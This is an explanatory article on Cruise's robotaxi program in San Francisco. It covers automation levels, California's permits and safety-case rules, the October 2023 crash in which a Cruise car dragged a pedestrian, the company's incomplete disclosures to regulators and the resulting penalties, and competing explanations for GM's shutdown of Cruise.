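# Cruise, carmaker ownership and the safety case for self-driving cars

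## Cruise, driverless cars and what a safety case is

Cruise was an American company that developed self-driving cars and, from June 2022 to October 2023, sold rides through San Francisco in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded it in 2013. They first planned to sell a $10,000 kit that would keep an Audi in its lane on the highway, but dropped it to work on driving in cities. In March 2016 they sold the company, then about 40 people, to General Motors (GM). GM largely left Cruise to run itself and put more than $10 billion into it, according to Wessling (2024), *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, Cruise halted its driverless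 service across the country within days, and Vogt resigned in November. The company put cars back on the road in 2024 with people driving or supervising them, but that December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi work. By February 2025 GM had absorbed what remained of Cruise and planned to use its technology in privately owned cars.

A robotaxi is a car for hire that an automated driving system drives. People still disagree about why Cruise's robotaxi business failed. Some blame the crash and what the company told regulators about it, while others blame the cost of the work or the carmaker that owned Cruise. The answer matters because other companies now carry passengers in robotaxis, and somebody has to decide what evidence a company must produce before it does so.

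### Levels of automation

News reports use "self-driving" for several different things. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts them into levels from 0 to 5, according to how much of the driving the machine does and who has to step in when it can't. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels a human is still responsible for watching the road, so these features count as driver assistance. GM's Super Cruise, which GM developed separately from Cruise, is a Level 2 system. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep looking ahead. Wessling reported in December 2024 that GM offered it on more than 20 models and that drivers were covering over 10 million miles a month with it.

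At Level 3, known as eyes-off driving, the person in the driver's seat may look away. In slow highway traffic, for example, they could answer email, but they would have to take the wheel again when the jam cleared and the car sounded its alert. Level 4 removes that duty. A Level 4 car drives only in the conditions its designers planned for, and if it meets something it can't handle, it has to stop without human help. Level 5 would work anywhere a person could drive. Cruise's robotaxis were Level 4 cars.

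California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) draws its main legal line between Levels 2 and 3. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set conditions, while it is engaged. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the state adopted in 2026, applies the term to Levels 3, 4 and 5. It defines the driving task to include steering, braking, watching for objects, planning maneuvers and sounding the horn, but not choosing the destination. The companion rules on commercial use, in California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, exclude driver assistance. A carmaker can therefore sell Level 2 systems in California without an autonomous-vehicle permit, but a company needs one to put even a single Level 4 car on a public street.

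Driverless operation means driving with no human driver in the vehicle, whether or not passengers are aboard. It differs from Level 4, which describes what engineers designed a system to do. A company can keep a trained person behind the wheel of a Level 4 car indefinitely, and Cruise did so for years before it began operating without one.

### Limits and backups

The "set conditions" are the system's operating domain, which standards call the "operational design domain": the roads, places, speeds and weather for which engineers designed it. Cruise's first paid driverless service had a narrow domain. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's other regulator of robotaxis, allowed 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It also ruled out heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow, so a car on an approved street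 at 3 a.m. would still have been outside its domain in heavy fog. A regulator can also shrink an existing service's area. The DMV later barred the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company and Cruise's main rival, from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

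A safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over. If a cyclist swerves around an open car door and the self-driving car doesn't slow down, the safety driver brakes. California's testing rules require this person to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of license and be able to take control immediately.

Once the safety driver leaves the car, remote assistance staff in an office do some of the driver's job. They view the car's surroundings through its cameras and advise it, usually without steering it. Suppose a delivery truck blocks the lane and a robotaxi waits behind it because its software can't determine whether the truck is about to move. A remote assistant checks the camera feed and tells the car it may go around, and the car does its own steering. California distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers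 or brakes in real time.

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 or 800 miles from San Francisco. No remote supervisor was continuously watching the car in the October 2023 crash. Assistants connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Separate crews in San Francisco recovered disabled cars. This kind of arrangement can get a stuck car moving again, but it can't replace a safety driver in the second before a collision.

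A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car tries to reach after a fault or crash. If a sensor fails on a quiet street, the car pulls over to the curb and waits, which is probably its best option. But a car that stops on a light-rail track also meets the definition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk isn't guaranteed to be small, and that the SAE document defining the term excludes safety from its scope.

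San Francisco's transport agencies had already told the CPUC of 92 unplanned robotaxi stops reported through 911 calls between late May and the end of December 2022. Most involved Cruise cars. The agencies also complained that Cruise cars had blocked buses and light-rail vehicles, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, and run over a fire hose. The CPUC described these reports and complaints in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) and agreed that a car stopped in an unsafe place is a hazard until someone moves it. In the October 2023 crash, the car dragged the pedestrian because it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over.

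### Who gives permission

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. No federal agency approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the standards as mostly measurable requirements for equipment and performance. In Cruise's time, none of them covered how well an automated driving system drives.

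A vehicle that can't meet a standard needs an exemption, and the main kind covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Cruise's robotaxis were modified Chevrolet Bolts with steering wheels and pedals, so they had little need for one. In February 2022, Cruise and GM asked for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls that Cruise meant to build in large numbers. NHTSA still had not granted it in September 2023.

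Most of NHTSA's power applies once a car is on the road. The agency can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if it finds one. For a driverless car, a recall may just be a software update. In 2022, Cruise recalled 80 cars and updated their software after a crash that June. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, since amended, also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

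States grant permission to operate driverless cars, and California divides that job between two agencies. The DMV decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a driver. The CPUC regulates passenger transport and describes its permit as an additional requirement only for companies that want to carry members of the public. A robotaxi company therefore needs both permits, and if the DMV suspends the one it issued, the company's authority to run a commercial passenger service lapses automatically. Both agencies also distinguish testing from deployment, where deployment means offering the service commercially outside a test program. A deployment permit can cover a very small fleet.

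Cruise collected its permissions step by step over eight years:

- In 2015 the DMV let Cruise test on public roads with a safety driver.
- On October 15, 2020, the DMV allowed tests with no driver. The permit covered five cars on designated streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph, by day or night but not in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to SFBay's *Cruise gets green light to test driverless cars on SF streets* (2020).
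- On June 4, 2021, the CPUC let Cruise carry the public in driverless test cars, free of charge. Eight companies then held driverless testing permits, but only Cruise could take passengers, as reported by Jones (2021), in *California Approves A Pilot Program For Driverless Rides*.
- On September 30, 2021, the DMV issued Cruise a deployment permit for parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and in no more than light rain or light fog. The California DMV (2021) gave Waymo one the same day.
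- On February 28, 2022, the CPUC (2022) allowed both companies to charge fares with a safety driver in the car.
- On June 2, 2022, the commission approved fares for Cruise's overnight driverless rides, in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). No company in California had held such a permit before.
- On August 10, 2023, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, and set no limit on the number of cars. The vote was 3–1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

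Before the August vote, Cruise could already give free driverless rides across the whole city at any time of day, as the CPUC (2023) noted when it announced the result. It was running 300 cars in San Francisco at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The vote let Cruise charge for rides during the day and across the whole city, which gave it a reason to put more cars out. The city asked the commission to put the decision on hold.

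For the DMV's 2021 deployment permit, a manufacturer had to describe its operating domain, show $5 million in insurance or a bond, and write a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. It also had to certify that it had tested its cars and judged them safe for public roads. The CPUC reviewed a different document, the Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car, get out safely and reach the company during a trip. The commission left the car's technical ability to the DMV, so it declined to cap the fleet. It also did not require applicants to meet any threshold of past performance. San Francisco wanted measures of that kind before any expansion. The commission found the incidents the city cited concerning but too anecdotal to change its decision, and promised to work on better data.

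Neither agency required a safety case at that time. California began to demand one in April 2026.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has three parts. The claim is what the company wants others to accept. The evidence includes test results, analyses and driving logs. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim.

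Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis will not carry passengers through fog too thick for their sensors. The argument might be that each car continually measures visibility and pulls over before it falls below the car's stopping distance. As evidence, the company could offer trials in artificial fog, brake measurements and logs from foggy nights. Setting out the reasoning this way lets a critic challenge a specific step. For example, the engineers might have measured the brakes only on dry pavement, though fog leaves the road wet. The test results would then be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the car can stop in time in fog.

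California's 2026 rules set the safety case's top-level claim, requiring the manufacturer to show that its system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury" or worse injury. The supporting material must address at least 14 subjects, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide to the regulations by the law firm Covington. Many of these subjects concern things outside the car. For example, a company seeking to run driverless cars has to describe how it trains its remote assistants, state the average and longest delays in the connection between assistant and vehicle, and explain how it investigates incidents.

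Some companies objected that this goes beyond the industry's usual meaning of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as Covington notes, so the central claim has no numerical threshold. The rules do set minimum test mileage. Before a company may apply for commercial deployment of light vehicles, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

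Two technical standards guide this work for vehicles. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires a developer to build a safety case for the whole autonomous product that addresses a long list of hazards and topics, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for and reduce dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design falls short, as when a car's software fails to recognize a person lying in the road. Ordinary testing for faults can miss these dangers. The engineers who examined the October 2023 crash for Cruise reported no hardware or software failure.

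A safety record is narrower than a safety case. It is a count of the miles, crashes and injuries so far. Analysts judge a record by comparing it with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. They have to choose which crashes to count, because people seldom report a scraped bumper, while a robotaxi company may have to report every light contact. One common choice is the police-reportable crash, which is serious enough that a reasonable person would report it to the police.

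When the CPUC reviewed Cruise's record in August 2023, the company had reported five collisions under its paid driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. The CPUC found that encouraging. San Francisco used broader data and concluded that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes far more often than average human drivers. The commission replied that the city was extrapolating from about 790,000 miles, too few to support the comparison. Commissioner John Reynolds said when the vote was announced that the data to judge driverless cars against human drivers did not yet exist.

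A good record belongs in a safety case as one piece of evidence. It provides the most information about common events and very little about rare ones. Five collisions without an injury could not show what a Cruise car would do with a person trapped underneath it, and that happened less than eight weeks after the vote.

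## The crash of 2 October 2023 and what Cruise told regulators

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street in downtown San Francisco. Most of the public evidence about what happened to her comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told the authorities about it. Cruise filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024, with long passages of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

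The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety practices in general. Quinn Emanuel was working for GM as well as Cruise. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. Koopman combined the two reports into a single timeline and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out. He recommends treating the reports as the most favorable account Cruise could give.

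### Ten seconds on Fifth Street

The Cruise car, with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light in the curb lane, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra on its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. The woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

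| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | about 15 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 mph | Cruise's software loses continuous track of her |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
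| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The Cruise car stops |
| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

The car gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane. Its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the car reached the crosswalk. Koopman objects that California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The code also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so the car may not have broken the law, and Koopman calls it only a potential violation. Whether or not it was one, he argues, slowing for her would have given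 the car more time to react when she came back into its lane.

### Could the car have stopped?

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. At that moment she had just landed in the lane, and the car was traveling at 18.4 mph, 21.5 feet from the point of impact.

The steady deceleration needed to stop within a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

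a = v² / 2d = 27.0² / (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 ft/s² ≈ 0.53 g

This assumes that the brakes respond instantly. If they took 0.2 seconds, the car would cover another 5.4 feet at full speed and have 16.1 feet left. The required deceleration would be about 22.6 ft/s², or 0.70 g. Exponent's deadline allows for some brake delay, so 0.70 g is the fairer figure to compare with it.

A car can brake that hard. Exponent's estimates of how long a human driver would take to stop from similar speeds imply braking at about 0.7 g, and this car's deceleration after the impact peaked at 1.17 g. But it averaged only 0.44 g, and at that rate the car would have needed nearly 26 feet to stop. The calculation therefore supports Exponent's finding, provided the car braked hard as well as promptly.

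The software sent its braking command about half a second after the deadline, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. If the brakes had taken hold at 0.70 g with ten feet to go, the car would still have hit her, but at about 11 mph instead of 18.6. Exponent acknowledged that earlier braking could have made the collision less severe, but did not estimate by how much.

In the blog post announcing the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". That is true only of a system that does nothing until the pedestrian lands in its lane, which leaves no time to recognize her before the deadline for braking. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of one of the Cruise car's cameras. A system that treated that crash as a reason to brake would have had about 2.1 seconds to act. Exponent's summary suggests that the impact "may not have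 been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available. This comparison slightly underestimates quick drivers, because a braking car travels only about half as far as it would at a steady speed in the same time. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough to stop in time. Most drivers would have been slower, so Exponent's conclusion is probably right for a typical driver.

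### Prediction, tracking and the decision to move

The first failure was in prediction. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths that Cruise's software had predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked each path for conflict with the Cruise car's own route but not with the other path. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the car could have slowed down because a crash was about to happen in the next lane, without calculating where she would land. Instead it held its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her and then gently sped up.

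The software also lost track of her. It had followed her for more than half a minute, but after the Nissan hit her it recognized her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car finally braked for an unidentified patch of "occupied space" in the lane, which the designers had programmed the software to treat as a possible person. Koopman counts that precaution among the things that went right, although the car braked too late to avoid hitting her.

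The software made its worst error after the car had stopped. It located a collision by the position of the nearest tracked object just before contact. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected little of her except one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software determined that the car had hit something with its side. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side impact it was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

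Even then, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But an error in its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them. It ended the maneuver because her body was making a wheel slip, which it registered as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

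Koopman writes that the car in effect forgot it had just run over a pedestrian. Exponent did not think the failure to identify her as a person caused the pullover, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when it chose how to respond to a collision. This makes Cruise's design choice look worse, because its engineers had allowed a car that might have hit a person to drive on without asking anyone, as long as it had classed the collision as a side impact. Koopman suspects they were responding to complaints about robotaxis blocking streets, but the published parts of the report do not give this reason. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

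Remote assistance could not have prevented this, because the car asked for help but did not wait for it. According to a Cruise employee's notes from the following week, one remote operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about these operators only after Cruise's mass layoff in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

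The remote staff's own failures came afterward. No one at Cruise appears to have called 911. A bystander did, about two minutes after the crash. When emergency crews arrived, they had to tell the remote staff through the car's voice link to keep the car still. Cruise's incident team, relying on information from remote assistance, first rated the crash as minor and took about two hours to raise it to the highest level. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the impact.

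### The other driver's part

Cruise argued in its defense that the Nissan had caused the crash. Quinn Emanuel agreed that it would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver, who fled the scene. The police judged that driver "most at fault", though they also cited the pedestrian. Cruise employees argued that nobody could have designed for such a sequence, using phrases like "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Vogt called it an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

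Koopman replies that the Nissan's driver had nothing to do with the dragging. The Nissan put the woman in the Cruise car's path, but Cruise's software made the car drive on after it had stopped. He also thinks Cruise took too narrow a view of what it should have foreseen. If the woman had seen the Nissan coming and run back toward the curb, she would have crossed the Cruise car's lane without being hit first, and the car would still have been speeding up toward her. A developer can plan for people suddenly coming back into the lane without imagining each way it might happen.

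Koopman also does not accept rarity as an excuse, because road safety depends heavily on rare events. Deaths are rare enough that statisticians count them per 100 million miles. He wants developers to list severe hazards in advance and decide how the car should respond to each, even those it has never encountered.

His case is strongest on the dragging. A month later Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car still, and the update did not depend on predicting how someone might end up underneath. The first impact is harder to judge, because Exponent thought some reasonable drivers would have reacted to the Nissan's collision, while others might not have noticed it or would have seen no need to react.

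### Who knew about the dragging

Contractors at the scene were the first to have evidence of the dragging. One took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had some understanding that the woman had been dragged. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the files on the usual internal channel. He thought this was meant to protect the woman's privacy. The files were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

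Cruise's leaders were focused on press coverage. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, knew about the dragging that night. Two people recalled a discussion of it in the company's online "war room" but couldn't say who had taken part.

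The car's full video, 45 seconds long with nine camera views, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m., the company's director of systems integrity worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in the war room's chat channel, which had 77 employees. Staff discussed it at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. More than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise briefed any regulator.

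The leaders considered correcting the statement that Cruise had published overnight, but decided not to. One participant recalled that they thought editing it would hurt the company's credibility. They also chose not to give reporters the full video.

### What each audience saw

Cruise planned to play the full video at the official briefings on October 3 and wait for questions, which employees called letting the video "speak for itself". The plan worked in only one of the briefings.

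- **The press** saw a shorter video that stopped at the impact. Cruise also told reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. It kept giving out that line well into the afternoon, hours after its leaders knew better. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, on the word of a San Francisco politician. Cruise had chosen not to answer the magazine's questions.
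- **NHTSA** met Cruise at 10:30 a.m. At a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The video then repeatedly froze or went blank, and at one point the presenter paused it at the impact to take questions and didn't restart it. Nobody from Cruise described what was missing. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 p.m.
- **The DMV** met Cruise at 11:30 a.m. Nobody explained that the car had dragged the woman, and the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played.
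- **The CPUC** had a phone call with Cruise at about 12:30 p.m. The employee who made the call followed talking points that left out the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst who took the call denies it.
- **San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies** saw the full video at 3:30 p.m. without interruptions. They noticed the second movement, had Cruise replay the video several times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise confirmed that it was. These agencies had no power over its permits.

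The mayor's office had seen the video too, again with connection trouble, and did not ask about the dragging.

The DMV later suspended Cruise partly for what the company had failed to disclose at their meeting. The department said the video Cruise showed there ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said Cruise had shown the full version, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but that connection problems might have hidden the end.

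Two later events support that reading. On October 13, Cruise showed the DMV a different, longer compilation that left out the camera angles showing the pullover most clearly. Cruise employees recalled an official objecting that it was not the video the department had seen before and asking for the nine-camera view, which suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the full version. But when the city agencies watched the full version without interruptions, the second movement was obvious even to Cruise employees who had not known about it, one of whom compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning". DMV officials would probably have asked about it if they had watched to the end.

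Cruise's employees knew an important fact and kept quiet about it, regardless of which video the company played. Some were relieved, and one interviewee had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting said afterward, "we dodged a bullet".

The written reports are clearer evidence because no connection problem could affect them. NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's one-day report, filed at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, left out both the pullover and the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about either, but the deputy general counsel, who was among those responsible for approving it, did know. The ten-day report, which the paralegal filed on October 10 without a lawyer's review, repeated the same account and added that there were "no updates". Cruise finally acknowledged that its car had pulled the woman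 forward in its 30-day report, on November 3, after GM had pressed it to do so.

Cruise's October 19 answer to the CPUC's written questions was also incomplete. It said that the car had pulled over but not that it had dragged the pedestrian, though Cruise included the full video.

### Suspension, recall and departures

On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided to keep it running, citing its overall record. Cruise also had expansion plans at stake. The DMV had limited Cruise's fleet after one of its cars and a fire truck collided on August 17, and DMV officials were already due to visit on October 3 to discuss adding cars.

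NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media. At a meeting the same day, state officials accused Cruise of misleading them. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. First, the car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians. Second, Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover had hindered the department's oversight and put the public at risk. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. To get its permits back, it had to explain what caused the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and say why it had not initially shared complete data. Koopman thinks the DMV was reacting more to feeling duped by Cruise than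 to the crash itself, though the DMV's first reason concerned only the car.

On November 2, with its driverless service already paused, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. After some collisions, including those with a pedestrian low on the ground, the cars might pull over when they should stay put. Cruise promised to update the software before resuming driverless service.

Autoblog (2024) reported that Cruise fired nine executives over the crash, including the chief operating officer and the chief legal and policy officer. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among people directly or indirectly involved in briefing the government. On December 14, Cruise announced that it would cut its workforce by 24%.

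### The penalties

The smallest government penalty came from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In December 2023, the commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. In January 2024, an administrative law judge asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $112,500, the statutory fine of $7,500 a day for the 15 days before the commission had the full details.

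Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, and the commission approved it in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum penalty and reported that Cruise had also agreed to give the CPUC and NHTSA reports on its collisions in California. Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024), so the fullest public account of the crash remained the one Cruise had commissioned.

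The federal penalty was larger. On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). NHTSA's order gave Cruise 30 days to pay. According to the order, Cruise had also checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its reporting. The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could add a third, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. During that time Cruise had to report regularly on its self-driving operations and meet with the agency every quarter (Insurance Journal, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*, 2024).

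In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with a crime and agreed to defer the case. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program, and report on it every year. If Cruise breaks the three-year agreement, prosecutors can prosecute the original charge.

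The three government penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, who survived. SFist reported that payment as $8 million, while Koopman cites a reported range of $8 million to $12 million.

The criminal case also complicates Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 finding, its most favorable to Cruise, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm reasoned that Cruise would probably not have sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash if it had meant to hide the dragging. Prosecutors acknowledged that Cruise had sent the video, but charged the company with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the federal investigation. Cruise admitted the charge under the agreement.

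## Four explanations of why Cruise ended

The government penalties did not end Cruise. They totaled less than GM spent on the company in a day, on average, in 2024, when Cruise cost GM $1.3 billion, according to Jessica Mathews (2024) in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*. GM also did not decide to stop funding robotaxis until fourteen months after the crash. By then Cruise had replaced its leaders, rewritten the faulty software and put cars back on the road with safety drivers.

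People who disagree about why Cruise ended are often explaining different events. Some explain why a car dragged a woman along Fifth Street, others why California suspended the driverless permits, and others why GM gave up in December 2024 when Cruise was close to restarting. A correct explanation of one of these events may not help much in explaining the others.

### GM's account: robotaxis cost too much

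GM (2024) attributed its decision to the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It did not mention the crash. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts the same day that "a robotaxi business is not GM's core business", as SupplyChainBrain reported.

GM could have ended Cruise without believing that it was unsafe or would fail, simply because it had a better use for the money. A carmaker gets paid when it sells a car, but a robotaxi operator has to pay for the car and earn the money back in fares, while also paying people to test the cars, repair them and help them when they get stuck. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could probably have built a large fleet and brought in revenue, but that profit was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". Super Cruise, GM's driver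 assistance system, earns subscription fees from cars that GM is selling anyway. In Reuters' *GM's Cruise exit turns focus on challenges of scaling robotaxis* (2024), Bryant Walker Smith compared the two businesses by saying he would rather have someone pay him $100 a month than borrow a lot of money from him up front.

This account explains the timing well. SupplyChainBrain reported that Cruise planned to start running cars without safety drivers in Houston at the end of that December. As the launch approached, senior managers decided that the cost and time of getting back on the road outweighed the benefits, according to people familiar with the matter. GM's last round of funding, $850 million in June, would have lasted only into the first quarter of 2025. So just as the restart was due, GM had to decide whether to put in more money.

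GM's account is weaker on competition. Cruise had only one major rival in the United States, Waymo. Mathews points out that GM executives had spent more than a year insisting they were still committed. In the summer of 2023 both companies were operating in San Francisco, but Waymo then kept expanding while Cruise was shut down. "Competitors were advancing while they were off the road," Jason Petitte, an analyst at the investment firm Kovitz, told Reuters. Some of the competition that GM cited therefore resulted from the crash and its aftermath. GM had also known for years that robotaxis were expensive, and had still set a target of $50 billion in annual revenue from fares and subscriptions by 2030. Its announcement did not explain why it no longer believed in that figure.

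Not everyone accepts that the money was unavailable. GM said some potential investors had shown interest. Reilly Brennan, a venture capitalist who backs self-driving companies, thought GM could have "unlocked billions in value" by keeping Cruise until Waymo went public. Vogt called GM "a bunch of dummies". If records showed that outside investors had offered to cover most of the cost, or that GM's board had decided soon after the crash to leave the business, GM's account would look like a cover for another reason.

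A carmaker that ran robotaxis at a profit would also be evidence against this explanation, or at least against the part about core business. GM has kept open the option of trying. Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer, said in Business Insider's *GM Killed Cruise, but Don't Count It Out of the Robotaxi Race* (2026) that the automation GM is building for personal cars could later be used for driverless ride-hailing. According to Fortune (2026), Barra still held in September 2026 that personal cars suit GM better than running fleets, and she said that Cruise had left the company useful technology and talent. Both positions make sense if GM objects to paying for a fleet before the technology is ready, rather than to robotaxis themselves.

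### A self-inflicted wound

Quinn Emanuel called the DMV's suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes the government and the public. Cruise accepted these conclusions. It also maintained that its car had "unavoidably" hit the woman, and that she was the first pedestrian a Cruise car had injured in more than five million miles. Together, these claims imply that a company with a defensible car lost its permits because its staff would not say plainly what the car had done.

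Quinn Emanuel's review supports only half of this explanation. The firm did not examine vehicle safety, so the claim that the driving was defensible is Cruise's own, and Exponent's engineering findings support it only in part. But the explanation could be right even if the driving was flawed, as long as regulators were willing to treat a fully reported crash as an engineering problem, with a recall, a software update and a return to service. Koopman, who criticizes the driving severely, comes close to agreeing. He writes that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. For Smith, the "undeniably egregious" part of the affair was Cruise's failure to tell reporters, and so the public, the whole truth.

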